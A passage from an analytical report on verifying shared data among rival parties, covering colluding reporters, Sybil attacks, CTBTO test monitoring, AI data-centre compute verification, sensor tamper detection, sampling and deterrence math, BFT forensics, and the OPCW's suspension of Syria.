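With 80 per cent liars and an honest average of 0.8, this happens as soon as the liars' average exceeds 0.2, which fits the sharp fall in the table. Wu and colleagues also tried refusing contributors whose reputation was below a threshold of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, which kept quality above 0.9 even with 80 per cent colluding. Such screening works only if the liars already have worse records than the honest contributors, so it would not exclude C, whose score after 98 honest weeks is 0.99.

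Weighting reports by reputation can be worse than ignoring reputation when liars build up good scores before they lie. Suppose three liars, C, E and G, have each earned a score of 0.99, for a total of 2.97. The four honest states have older instruments and score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 2.9. An ordinary median would withstand the three liars, but a median that weights each report by its sender's score would let them control the result.

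Once liars control the estimate, the scores will strengthen their position. Wu and colleagues count a reading as good if it is close to the system's estimate, so honest members would lose reputation in every round and the liars would gain it. The seven states could avoid this by updating scores only from cases that an inspector has settled, though there might be very few of those.

### False identities and new names

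In an open network, a participant can join many times under different names. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot prevent this under realistic conditions. Even if every newcomer had to solve a puzzle that uses up computing power, a participant with ten times the minimum resources could pass as ten members. If newcomers could solve their puzzles at different times, one participant could create an unlimited number of names. The dishonest fraction f/n would then no longer measure the share of participants who are dishonest, because f counts names and one liar can have many. An open network of AI agents would be especially exposed, since an operator can easily start more copies of an agent.

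The main defence is an authority that issues one identity to each real participant. Where that is impossible, a network can require substantial resources for each identity, which limits the attack to those who have enough resources.

A member with a bad record may also leave and rejoin under a new name. Under the beta formula, someone with three good reports and six bad ones scores 4/11, or 0.36, and could rejoin with a newcomer's score of 0.5. Srinivasan, Teitelbaum and Wu give newcomers a score of zero, so that nobody gains from a new name. However, this means that honest newcomers have no influence until they have built up a record, and at the start nobody trusts anybody. To build records faster, their beacons pose as ordinary sensors, ask one another for locations and judge the replies.

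A treaty among seven named states largely removes both problems, because C cannot join twice or come back as a different country. But the problems can return if the system gives weight to individual stations or companies. C could open 20 seismic stations that all report a quiet week, or close a station with a bad record and open another nearby. The states should therefore limit each state's total weight, however many stations it runs, and pass a closed station's record on to its replacement.

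### What fraction of liars these schemes provably tolerate

The proofs for these schemes cover less than the simulations. De Kerchove and Van Dooren prove that their procedure reaches a single answer, but not that the answer is close to the truth. Wu and colleagues prove that their scheme keeps contributors' data private and admits only eligible contributors, but their evidence for how it performs when 80 per cent of contributors lie comes from simulation. Ganeriwal and Srivastava state that many of their monitors rely on the assumption that most nearby sensors are honest.

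Srinivasan, Teitelbaum and Wu use a counting argument to show what fraction of liars a vote can withstand. In their network, a sensor trusts a beacon if at least half of the beacons in range of both vote for it, and 2k such neighbours are enough to withstand k colluding liars. With seven states, six would vote on C, and C would need three votes to be trusted. If C is honest, it gets at least three votes even if three of the others lie. If C is dishonest and has two accomplices, it gets only two votes. The vote therefore withstands three liars among seven, counting C if it lies, which is as many as the median withstands. The argument assumes that every honest voter already knows whether C has lied, which is hard to establish when only one station is close enough to check.

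No scoring rule can guarantee more than this against liars who first build an honest record. Suppose eight states all report honestly for 98 weeks, so each has a score of 0.99. In the 99th week, four report digging and four report quiet. Their past records are identical, so the two-worlds argument applies just as it did without scores. To tolerate a larger share of liars, the states would have to assume that the liars have lied before and that the monitor detected it.

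## Evidence that a member cannot falsify alone

Suppose that A and C are the only members of the treaty. C reports that its mountain district draws 40 megawatts, and A insists that the figure is 90. Every vote ends one to one, and the two reports look the same whether C is hiding a plant or A is framing C. The median is 65, which neither state believes, and a trust score helps only if one of them already has a record of lying. This differs from the agreement problem that three members cannot solve with unsigned messages, because nobody disputes what C reported.

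Reference data, such as an inspector's own reading, can settle whether a member's data is false. Someone could falsify almost any data, so it helps to ask what the member would have to do to falsify each source.

| Source | What C would have to do | What the source could miss |
|---|---|---|
| C's own electricity meter | Type in a different number | Anything C wants to hide |
| A sealed meter that inspectors own | Break the seal unnoticed, or bypass the meter | Power that takes another route |
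| Seismometers in B and D | Win over both states | Tremors too weak to cross the border |
| Satellite images from two rival states | Win over both, or camouflage the site | Anything underground |
| A visit by inspectors | Clear the site before they arrive | Whatever C has moved |

A's claim needs the same scrutiny. An image from A's satellite alone would not settle the dispute, since A might have forged it. If C's ally took a matching image, A could hardly have forged the evidence by itself.

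### Authentic data can still mislead

Data is authentic if it arrives exactly as the sensor produced it, but authentic data can still give a false picture of what happened.

Suppose inspectors install a sealed meter at the substation that feeds C's mountain district. The meter signs every hourly reading with a secret key that never leaves the box. It reports 40 megawatts with a valid signature, and the reading is accurate. But C has laid a second cable around the substation and draws another 50 megawatts through it. If A relied on the meter alone, it would conclude that the district uses 40 megawatts when it actually uses 90.

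A sensor that measures heat might expose the second cable, because nearly all the electricity a plant uses becomes heat, which C has to release somewhere.

### The network that listens for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, gathers data from a worldwide network similar to the seven states' pooled seismometers. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the complete network will have 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations of four kinds and 16 laboratories.

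| Type of station | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |

By February 2026 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization had certified 307 of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring network. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017.

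Local institutions operate the stations under contract. In Norway the seismology foundation NORSAR runs six of them, according to NORSAR's *About the Treaty*, and in Russia the Defence Ministry operates them. A state that wanted to test a weapon in secret might therefore be operating some of the sensors meant to detect the test.

The network protects its data at the station, before the data travels anywhere. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a presentation from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, sets out the steps:

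1. The operator locks the equipment in a vault, cabinet or building with a switch that registers any intrusion. For seismic and other waveform stations, the state of the switch travels with the data.
2. A security device generates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. The public key goes to an authority that issues a certificate for the station.
3. The station attaches a signature to each block of data.
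4. The data centre in Vienna and the member states' own centres check the signature. Vienna does not use data with a failed signature to detect events.

The station also accepts remote commands only with a valid signature, so an outsider cannot change its settings just by sending a command. Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* had recommended public keys for treaties with many members. If the members shared one secret key, any state that could check a signature could also forge one.

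Sandia's presentation names ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. If the network still uses the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects are broken or badly weakened, a forger might be able to sign false data in a station's name.

The network's second safeguard does not depend on signatures. Analysts watch each station for sudden changes in its background signal and compare its signals with those of other stations. *Putting the CTBT into practice* says that overlapping coverage adds to the assurance that nobody has tampered with the data to hide an event.

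Earthquakes make this comparison good at exposing false recordings. Suppose C feeds an old, quiet recording into its station before the signing step, so that the signature is valid. Within days, the neighbouring stations will record an earthquake somewhere in the region that is missing from C's data. To keep up the deception, C would have to add every such earthquake to its false recording, with the right timing and strength, almost as soon as it happened.

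According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, each state that has signed the test-ban treaty, rather than the CTBTO, makes the final judgement about who has broken it. Every signatory has full access to the raw and analysed data, so a member that distrusts the CTBTO's analysis can repeat it.

### Silence after an explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test on Russia's White Sea coast killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and radiation rose in a nearby city. American experts suspected that the test involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile. On 10 August, according to The Moscow Times (2019), the CTBTO announced that four of its stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion.

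On 10 August, the two radionuclide stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) describes a CTBTO simulation in which the radioactive cloud reached them on 10 and 11 August. Webb's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (2019) reports that only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data by 13 August. Two of the stations that had stopped transmitting, Peleduy and Bilibino, were working again by 20 August and had begun to send their backlogged data.

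Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending the data was voluntary and that the organisation's mandate did not cover weapons development. The treaty has still not entered into force.

According to *Guest Post* (Pollack, 2019), a scientist at the Middlebury Institute calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another. This makes coincidence a poor explanation, but a genuine network fault remains possible because stations that share a network can fail together.

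Several analysts thought switching off the stations would have been futile. Jeffrey Lewis, also at Middlebury, told Reuters that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. He was right about the explosion itself, which other stations had recorded and Rosatom had acknowledged.

But Russia may have wanted to hide what exploded. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* explains that the mix of radioactive isotopes in the air can distinguish a reactor from an atomic battery and help scientists model a device. Foreign stations provided little overlapping coverage for measuring that mix. In the CTBTO's simulation, the cloud stayed almost entirely over Russian territory, according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*. The foreign stations with the best chance of analysing it were in Mongolia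 and northern China, and the CTBTO published no results from them. A station in Norway detected raised radiation, but the wind was blowing away from Norway.

Russia's weather service later listed four isotopes it found near the site. Pollack writes that these confirm nuclear fission but reveal little else. If Russia did silence the stations, it failed to hide the accident but may well have kept the engine's design secret. The seven states would have the same problem if everyone could detect C's tremors but only C's own stations could show what caused them.

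### Events too small for most stations

Overlap also weakens as an event gets smaller, because fewer stations can detect it. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. China called the accusation groundless.

CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so the network's data could not establish their cause.

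Others who examined the same few seconds reached different conclusions. A US official said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event and that there was "very little possibility" of its being anything but an explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that NORSAR found the pattern of waves consistent with an explosion but could neither confirm nor refute the charge. NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar, particularly when the data comes from a single good station.

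The United States alleges that China muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, a technique called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which estimated that decoupling reduces an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock and recorded a factor of 70 in salt. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. A decoupled 300-tonne explosion there would therefore look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes.

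Past recordings may help seismologists detect smaller explosions. They can slide the recording of a known explosion along a new recording and look for a match. With good examples from a known test site, this might reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less, according to a 2020 report that Liang cites. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied such matching to that day's data. Kitov notes three possibilities: the test was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened.

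The United States has also been making its own reference data. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes how it used conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. The seven states could dig a short tunnel in granite, set off a similar explosion and record it together, which would give their model examples that did not come from C or F alone.

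Other kinds of evidence have not settled the dispute. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive. The German institute SWP (2026) agrees that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but thinks Germany should take the accusation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. The lack of one is a reason for suspicion, though an innocent state may also struggle to explain a faint tremor.

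An on-site inspection would be a better test. The treaty allows one only after it enters into force, and nine of the 44 states that must first ratify it have not done so. The CTBTO is practising in the meantime, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

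### Checking a rival's data centre

Other countries can record the waves from an explosion, but a computation leaves few traces outside the building where it runs. A Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way for two rival states to check each other's data centres without revealing business secrets or customers' data. Suppose two such states, A and C, have agreed to run only AI models from an approved list, and A wants to check a data centre in C.

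The design relies on commitments. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same number. Once C has handed over the hash of a record, it cannot replace the record without A noticing. The hash does not reveal the record.

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of servers. They send A only the hashes, and C keeps the data.
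2. C receives a copy of everything the taps send and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the taps are not leaking its secrets.
3. At any later time, A picks some of the hashes at random and challenges C to produce the data behind them.
4. C enters this data into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room holds at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers. C trusts one, A trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
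5. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and tests whether it complied with the rules.
6. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and A and C both see it.

C must commit to all its records before it learns which ones A will check. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for the audit and false ones for the rest.

If C cannot produce the data, or the data does not match its hash, C fails the challenge. If a repeated computation gives a different result, C may have described its work falsely or there may have been a technical fault, so the difference leads to an investigation. Disagreement between the clusters also leads to an investigation. C's cluster could therefore block a true verdict but not force a false one, and blocking would draw attention to it.

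Cankaya argues that it is close to impossible for rival states to build a chip that they both trust, so A and C probably could not replace the three clusters with one shared chip, even if that seems less wasteful. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change is nearly undetectable even with an electron microscope. With three clusters, the two states would only have to inspect simple parts together, such as the glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre.

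Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. C would therefore have to record details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed at once.

The gap between authenticity and truth is smaller here than at C's substation, because the data passing through the taps is evidence of the activity that the rule restricts. A gap remains because A can challenge only what went through a tap. C might run a forbidden model in a building that A does not know about, or smuggle results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes guards, shielding and jamming, and expects them to limit hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. The paper is a draft open to corrections, and engineers have not yet built some of the parts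 its design needs.

### Testing the sensor itself

A tap or meter is reliable only if nobody has altered it. Under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors who wanted to use their own radiation detectors had to send them to the host country 30 days in advance, which gave the host time to tamper with them.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to detect whether a host has tampered with an inspector's detector. Before handing over the detector, the inspector uses it to measure a radioactive source 100 times, with random settings that the host does not know. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the same sequence and compares the results.

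Two honest measurements will still differ, because radioactive decay is random. The detector sorts gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. If pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j before and after, the measure of the difference is

(1/1,024) × Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all channels. The result is close to 1 if only chance is at work and larger if something else has changed.

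In the first attack, the host had removed 10 per cent of the nuclear material from a warhead. To hide the loss, hidden software in the detector duplicated 10 per cent of the gamma rays, but only between two and three o'clock on the Friday of the inspection. The random settings included the detector's clock, so some tests fell within that hour. Of the 100 repeated measurements, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold, compared with none when the detector was intact. In the second attack, the software adjusted any unusual total towards the expected one. This time, 70 of 100 measurements exceeded a higher threshold, compared with one false alarm from an intact detector.

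A check of the measurement program's source code would have missed both attacks, because the false instructions were in a separate software library. A signature would not have helped either if the detector signed the data after the software had changed it.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a more careful host could defeat the test. The tests used caesium, and the software might act only when it recognises weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. To detect such software, inspectors would have to bring samples of weapons material. For the same reason, the seven states should test C's seismometers with real digging as well as small explosions.

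### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can rarely check everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of C's reports is false, and that a check always exposes a false report. One random check finds an honest report with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent checks all find honest reports is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one lie is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of the reports are false, 300 checks have a 95.1 per cent chance of catching C (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one report in 10,000 is false, the chance is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰).

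| Checks | 1 in 100 false | 1 in 1,000 false | 1 in 10,000 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

If a fraction p of reports is false, about 3/p random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false report. The total number of reports hardly matters, so a huge data centre need not take more checks than a small one. Cankaya estimates the extra hardware needed to check 200,000 AI chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If 100 more chips produced zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen requests to a fairly small model, a day without a failed proof would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. That limit still allows nearly 5 million such requests a day.

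Whether a small share matters depends on what C is hiding. If C is hiding a plant that runs all year, every hourly report from the plant's district is false, so a single check of that district could expose it. If C needs to hide only one of the 8,760 hours in a year, 300 checks of different hours have a 3.4 per cent chance of finding it. In the earlier example of data poisoning, 300 checks have a 97.7 per cent chance of finding at least one false recording if 250 of C's 20,000 are false, but only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one false document in 88,000.

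If each check recognises a false report only half the time, the 95.1 per cent chance of detection in the first example drops to 77.8 per cent. More checks also make a false alarm more likely. If one check in 1,000 wrongly accuses an honest state, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks.

The formula also requires that C cannot predict or influence the choice of reports. With only two states, A can choose at random by itself. The seven states could each commit to a secret random number, reveal all the numbers together and use their sum to choose. The sum would be unpredictable if at least one state were honest, though the states would need a penalty for any state that refused to reveal its number.

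### When the fear of exposure is enough

A system that catches only some lies may still deter most of them. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell study members who are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. A procedure has a deterrence factor of ε if the honest members detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This guarantee does not rule out successful cheating.

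One of their methods makes it easy to raise ε. A member prepares several copies of an encrypted computation, and the other party opens all but one at random to check them. A member that falsifies one copy escapes only if that copy is the one left unopened. Two copies give ε = 1/2, and ten give ε = 9/10. Inspectors could check radiation detectors the same way by having ten built, dismantling nine at random and using the last.

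Cankaya expresses the resulting condition in terms of costs. If G is what C expects to gain by cheating and L is what it would lose if the others caught it, cheating does not pay when

ε × L > G.

With 300 checks and 1 per cent of reports false, ε is 0.951, so C is deterred if it would lose slightly more from exposure than it hopes to gain. With one false report in 10,000, the loss from exposure would have to be about 34 times the gain. But if C lies at that rate all year and the honest states make 300 new checks every week, they have a 79 per cent chance of catching it within the year.

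C can also improve its odds before it takes any risk. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the monitoring equipment, rehearse attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that work reliably. The true ε may then be lower than the honest states think.

All of this assumes that C fears exposure. Aumann and Lindell consider this realistic in business, politics and diplomacy, where a cheat could lose its reputation. It is less realistic for a state that is about to leave the treaty or expects its allies to shield it from penalties. North Korea refused inspectors access in 1993 even though its declaration had already aroused suspicion. If Russia silenced its stations on purpose in 2019, it evidently preferred suspicion to disclosure, and a network fault gave it an excuse.

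The loss from exposure also depends on whether anyone else believes the accusation. In the basic model of Aumann and Lindell, an honest member may know that C cheated but be unable to convince an outsider. *Calling out cheaters* extends the model by giving the honest member a certificate of the cheating, which it can publish and which nobody can forge to frame an innocent member. The paper argues that public humiliation and legal consequences are so much worse than private detection that even a small ε would deter cheating.

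## Proving deception and excluding a member

The seven states cannot get such a certificate for every kind of cheating. They might hold four kinds of evidence against C, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence against C | Innocent explanation | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory reports for the same week, both with C's signature | Someone stole C's key | The signature scheme |
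| A record that does not match C's earlier commitment | A damaged or mislaid file | C's account of what happened to the file |
| A failed audit | A faulty instrument | The auditors and their equipment |
| A report far from everyone else's | Unusual geology, or C alone is right | The other members |

C may sign only one report a week. If A produces two different reports that C signed for the same week, anyone with C's public key can check the signatures without trusting A or knowing anything about the mountain. A station that restarts from a backup might accidentally sign two reports for the same week, so the treaty should make double signing an offence even when it is accidental.

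A broken commitment is weaker evidence because changing a single character in a file produces a different hash. An outsider can see that the record does not match the commitment, but cannot tell whether C altered the record or a disk failed. If C hands over nothing, the outsider has only A's claim that it asked for the record. A failed audit convinces only those who trust the auditors. An outlier may be the one correct report.

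C will probably say that someone stole its key, whether or not this is true. The states could hold each member responsible for its key until it reports a theft, which would stop C from inventing a theft after the contradiction comes to light. But a thief could still frame C before it noticed the theft, and so could anyone able to forge signatures.

### Naming culprits after agreement fails

Contradictory signatures can also expose a group of liars. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies what honest members can prove after liars exceed the protocol's limit and make them record conflicting decisions. Most of its results concern protocols with n = 3t + 1 members, where t is the maximum number of liars the protocol can withstand. With seven members, t is two, and a decision needs 2t + 1 = 5 signatures.

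Suppose A holds five signatures for the finding "quiet" and B holds five for "digging", all from the same round of voting. Those ten signatures come from only seven members, so at least three members signed both findings. Honest members vote once per round, so the two lists prove that those three are dishonest. In general, with 3t + 1 members and 2t + 1 signatures per finding, the two lists share at least 2(2t + 1) − (3t + 1) = t + 1 members.

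Liars can make this harder to see by using two rounds. Suppose C, E and F are the liars.

1. In the first round, A, B, C, E and F sign "quiet", and A records it as final.
2. Before the next round, members must tell the new leader about any such vote, so that the leader does not propose something else. C, E and F leave theirs out. D and G truthfully have none to report.
3. The leader now has five signed statements that mention no vote for "quiet". It proposes "digging", and C, D, E, F and G sign it.

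C, E and F signed "quiet" and later signed statements that concealed it. Comparing the two sets of signatures therefore identifies all three, even though nobody has signed two findings in the same round.

Small details of the protocol determine whether anyone can make that comparison. In a signed version of PBFT, a widely used agreement protocol, the leader sends the five statements to everyone, so one honest member's records are enough to make the comparison. HotStuff, a related protocol that sends fewer messages, leaves the statements out. Its votes can instead include the number of the earlier round they rely on, or a hash of the evidence from that round. The table gives the results for seven members.

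| Protocol | Honest members' records needed | Liars it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT, all messages signed | 1 | 3 |
| HotStuff, votes include the round number | 1 | 3 |
| HotStuff, votes include a hash | 3 | 3 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | 4 | 1 |
| PBFT, votes authenticated with shared secrets | Any number | 0 |
| Algorand, a protocol for digital currency | Any number | 0 |

All six versions withstand two liars equally well, but the version of PBFT that uses shared secrets can't identify either liar, because anyone who can check a message could also have forged it.

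The first three results hold for three or four liars. With five, no proof is possible. Five liars can complete a round of voting by themselves, so there may be no honest member holding the incriminating messages.

If message delays have a known limit, the seven states could choose a protocol that withstands three liars instead of two, because tolerating t liars then requires only n = 2t + 1 members. But Sheng and colleagues prove that if four members lied and broke such a protocol, the others could identify at most one of them, even by pooling all their records. Giving up that accountability to tolerate one more liar seems like a poor exchange unless the states think three liars are likely.

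These proofs cover only conflicting decisions. A dishonest member that stalls the vote by staying silent leaves no contradictory signatures, and neither does C if it reports the same 40 megawatts to everyone.

### Why most accusations could be wrong

For lies of that sort, the states have to rely on audits and outliers, where false accusations are a serious danger. Suppose that deliberate falsehood is behind 1 per cent of anomalies, and faults, noise or unusual geology are behind the rest. A test catches 95 per cent of the deliberate cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones. Of 10,000 anomalies:

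| Cause | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, or 16 per cent. If p is the share of anomalies that are deliberate, s the share of those that the test catches and r the share of innocent ones that it flags, the chance that a flag is correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)r).

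If the seven states investigated 200 anomalies a year, they would make about ten false accusations and two true ones.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the cases that failed the first test, about 90 of the 95 guilty ones and 25 of the 495 innocent ones would also fail the second, so 78 per cent of the cases that failed both would be guilty. A third independent test would raise this to nearly 99 per cent. But if all the tests use the same seismometer recording, an instrument fault could make them all wrong.

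The states would need a false-flag rate of about one in 2,000 to reach 95 per cent with one test. To show that a test is this good, they would have to run it on roughly 6,000 innocent cases without a single false flag, and they are unlikely to have that many cases with known causes.

The result also depends on what the states knew beforehand. If other evidence already gave a 50 per cent chance that the data were deliberately false, the same single flag would be right 95 per cent of the time. Using the test on a district that satellite images have already made suspicious is therefore much safer than searching every district for anomalies and accusing whoever is flagged.

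F and D will also be falsely flagged more often than states with ordinary rock and new instruments, because F's granite and D's old clock will produce more innocent anomalies.

### Honest disputes that look like bad faith

Even a correct procedure can create distrust if the parties disagree about how to run it. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed the verified dismantling of a nuclear warhead. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) reports that the Americans and the British played the fictional countries of Tachonia and Avalonia, respectively. The two sides negotiated which equipment to use and how to use it, and the exercise ended with a visit to verify the dismantling of an Avalonian warhead.

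The monitors expected to test the equipment for tampering without having to justify themselves. The hosts expected to take an equal part in those tests, because a badly handled one could make an honest host appear to have failed verification. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive and controlling, and that the hosts doubted the monitors' sincerity because of their refusals.

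The two countries are close allies that can legally exchange nuclear secrets. An earlier exercise at Britain's Burghfield weapons plant in 2002 had gone the same way at first. Minor issues grew into "disagreement and mistrust" before the teams began to compromise (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017). Negotiation and procedure caused both episodes, not broken instruments. Among seven rivals, an honest mishap such as D's drifting clock would probably do more harm, since each would have a reason to suspect the others.

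The states could require members to report faults promptly, because a fault that D reports before anyone asks looks more innocent than one it discovers after an accusation. But C could prepare for a lie by reporting a plausible fault the week before.

Even when everyone agrees that a result is wrong, they may not know who caused it. Because of this attribution problem, a mismatch in Cankaya's data-centre checks leads only to an investigation. Repeating the check on other machines should help rule out a random fault, which will rarely recur. But a mistake in C's records, such as the wrong software version, would recur every time, just as a lie would.

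The computer clusters that do the checking raise the same problem. C's cluster can block a verdict against C, A's can block one that would clear C, and the two kinds of sabotage look alike to anyone outside the room.

### From ignoring one report to expulsion

When the evidence is weak, the states can take measures milder than expulsion. These are easier to reverse if they turn out to be wrong.

| Measure | What C loses | What the others lose | If C was honest |
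|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring one report | Its influence on one finding | One week's data | Next week's report counts again |
| Reducing its weight | Part of its influence on every finding | Some accuracy | Good reports restore its weight |
| Suspension | Its inputs or its votes, for a time | Perhaps C's cooperation | The others can lift it |
| Expulsion | Its membership and its treaty duties | C's data and access to its territory | C must agree to return |

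A single outlier justifies only ignoring the report and examining it more closely. Repeated outliers may justify lowering C's trust score, and a failed audit may justify suspending C's inputs while inspectors investigate.

The states must also apply each measure together. If A, B and D ignore C's report while E, F and G use it, the two groups may calculate different medians and reach opposite findings. They therefore need Byzantine agreement on the exclusion, in which C still takes part under the old rules.

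Expelling a member changes how many liars the group can withstand. If messages are unsigned or timing is unreliable, the group needs 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f liars. Any members beyond that number are slack.

| Situation | Members | Liars | Members needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any expulsion | 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| After expelling an honest member | 6 | 2 | 7 | −1 |
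| After expelling a liar | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Expelling D by mistake would leave six states, two of them liars, and no procedure could then guarantee agreement. Expelling C, if it is a liar, would leave two more members than agreement requires. C and E have good reason to frame D, because one successful false accusation would remove a witness and break the one-third condition for everybody else.

If q is the chance that an expelled member is a liar, expulsion changes the slack on average by

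2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1.

This is positive only if q exceeds one third. Expelling a state at random would give q = 2/7, slightly too low. But a positive average is not enough for the seven states, because they start with no slack, so a single mistake would end the guarantee.

The limit for finding the truth is less strict. If an honest station is wrongly expelled from a group of seven that includes two liars, four of the remaining six reports are still honest, so the median remains reliable. If the group included three liars, the same mistake would leave three honest stations and three liars, with no honest majority.

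The number of members also doesn't measure what each one can observe. If only B, C and D can detect the tremors, removing C's station leaves two, and there is no majority if those two disagree. The others would also lose C's grid data and the right to inspect its mountain. Expelling F by mistake would deprive them of the only state with experience of tunnelling through granite.

Suspending C's votes while keeping its duty to send data and admit inspectors would usually be better than expelling it. The other states could store C's reports without letting them count in its favour. If C's own station recorded digging, that recording would still be useful, because C has no reason to invent it. A suspended state may stop sending data, but its refusal would be a further breach, whereas an expelled state would have no obligations to the others.

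### Syria and the chemical weapons treaty

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has suspended a member, Syria, in this way. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and had to declare its whole chemical weapons programme. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that Syria shipped out in 2014. But inspectors kept finding gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and Syria did not resolve them.

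The case for punishing Syria came from investigations of attacks, not from checks of its declaration. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. If Syria used sarin in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons in 2014. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare its remaining weapons and settle every open question about its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

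On 21 April 2021 the Conference, in which every member has a seat, voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 87 votes for, 15 against, including Syria's, and 34 abstentions. Support was 85 per cent without abstentions and 64 per cent with them. Syria would therefore have kept its rights if the rule had required two thirds of the 136 states that voted or abstained. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, note that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

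Under OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the text of the decision, Syria lost three rights:

- to vote in the Conference and the Council
- to stand for election to the Council
- to hold office in either body or their subsidiaries

Syria remained bound by all its obligations. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that it also remained a member and could still attend meetings and submit documents. The organisation could not expel Syria because its rules do not allow it to take away membership, according to Syria Direct. In November 2023 the Conference went further and adopted collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023).

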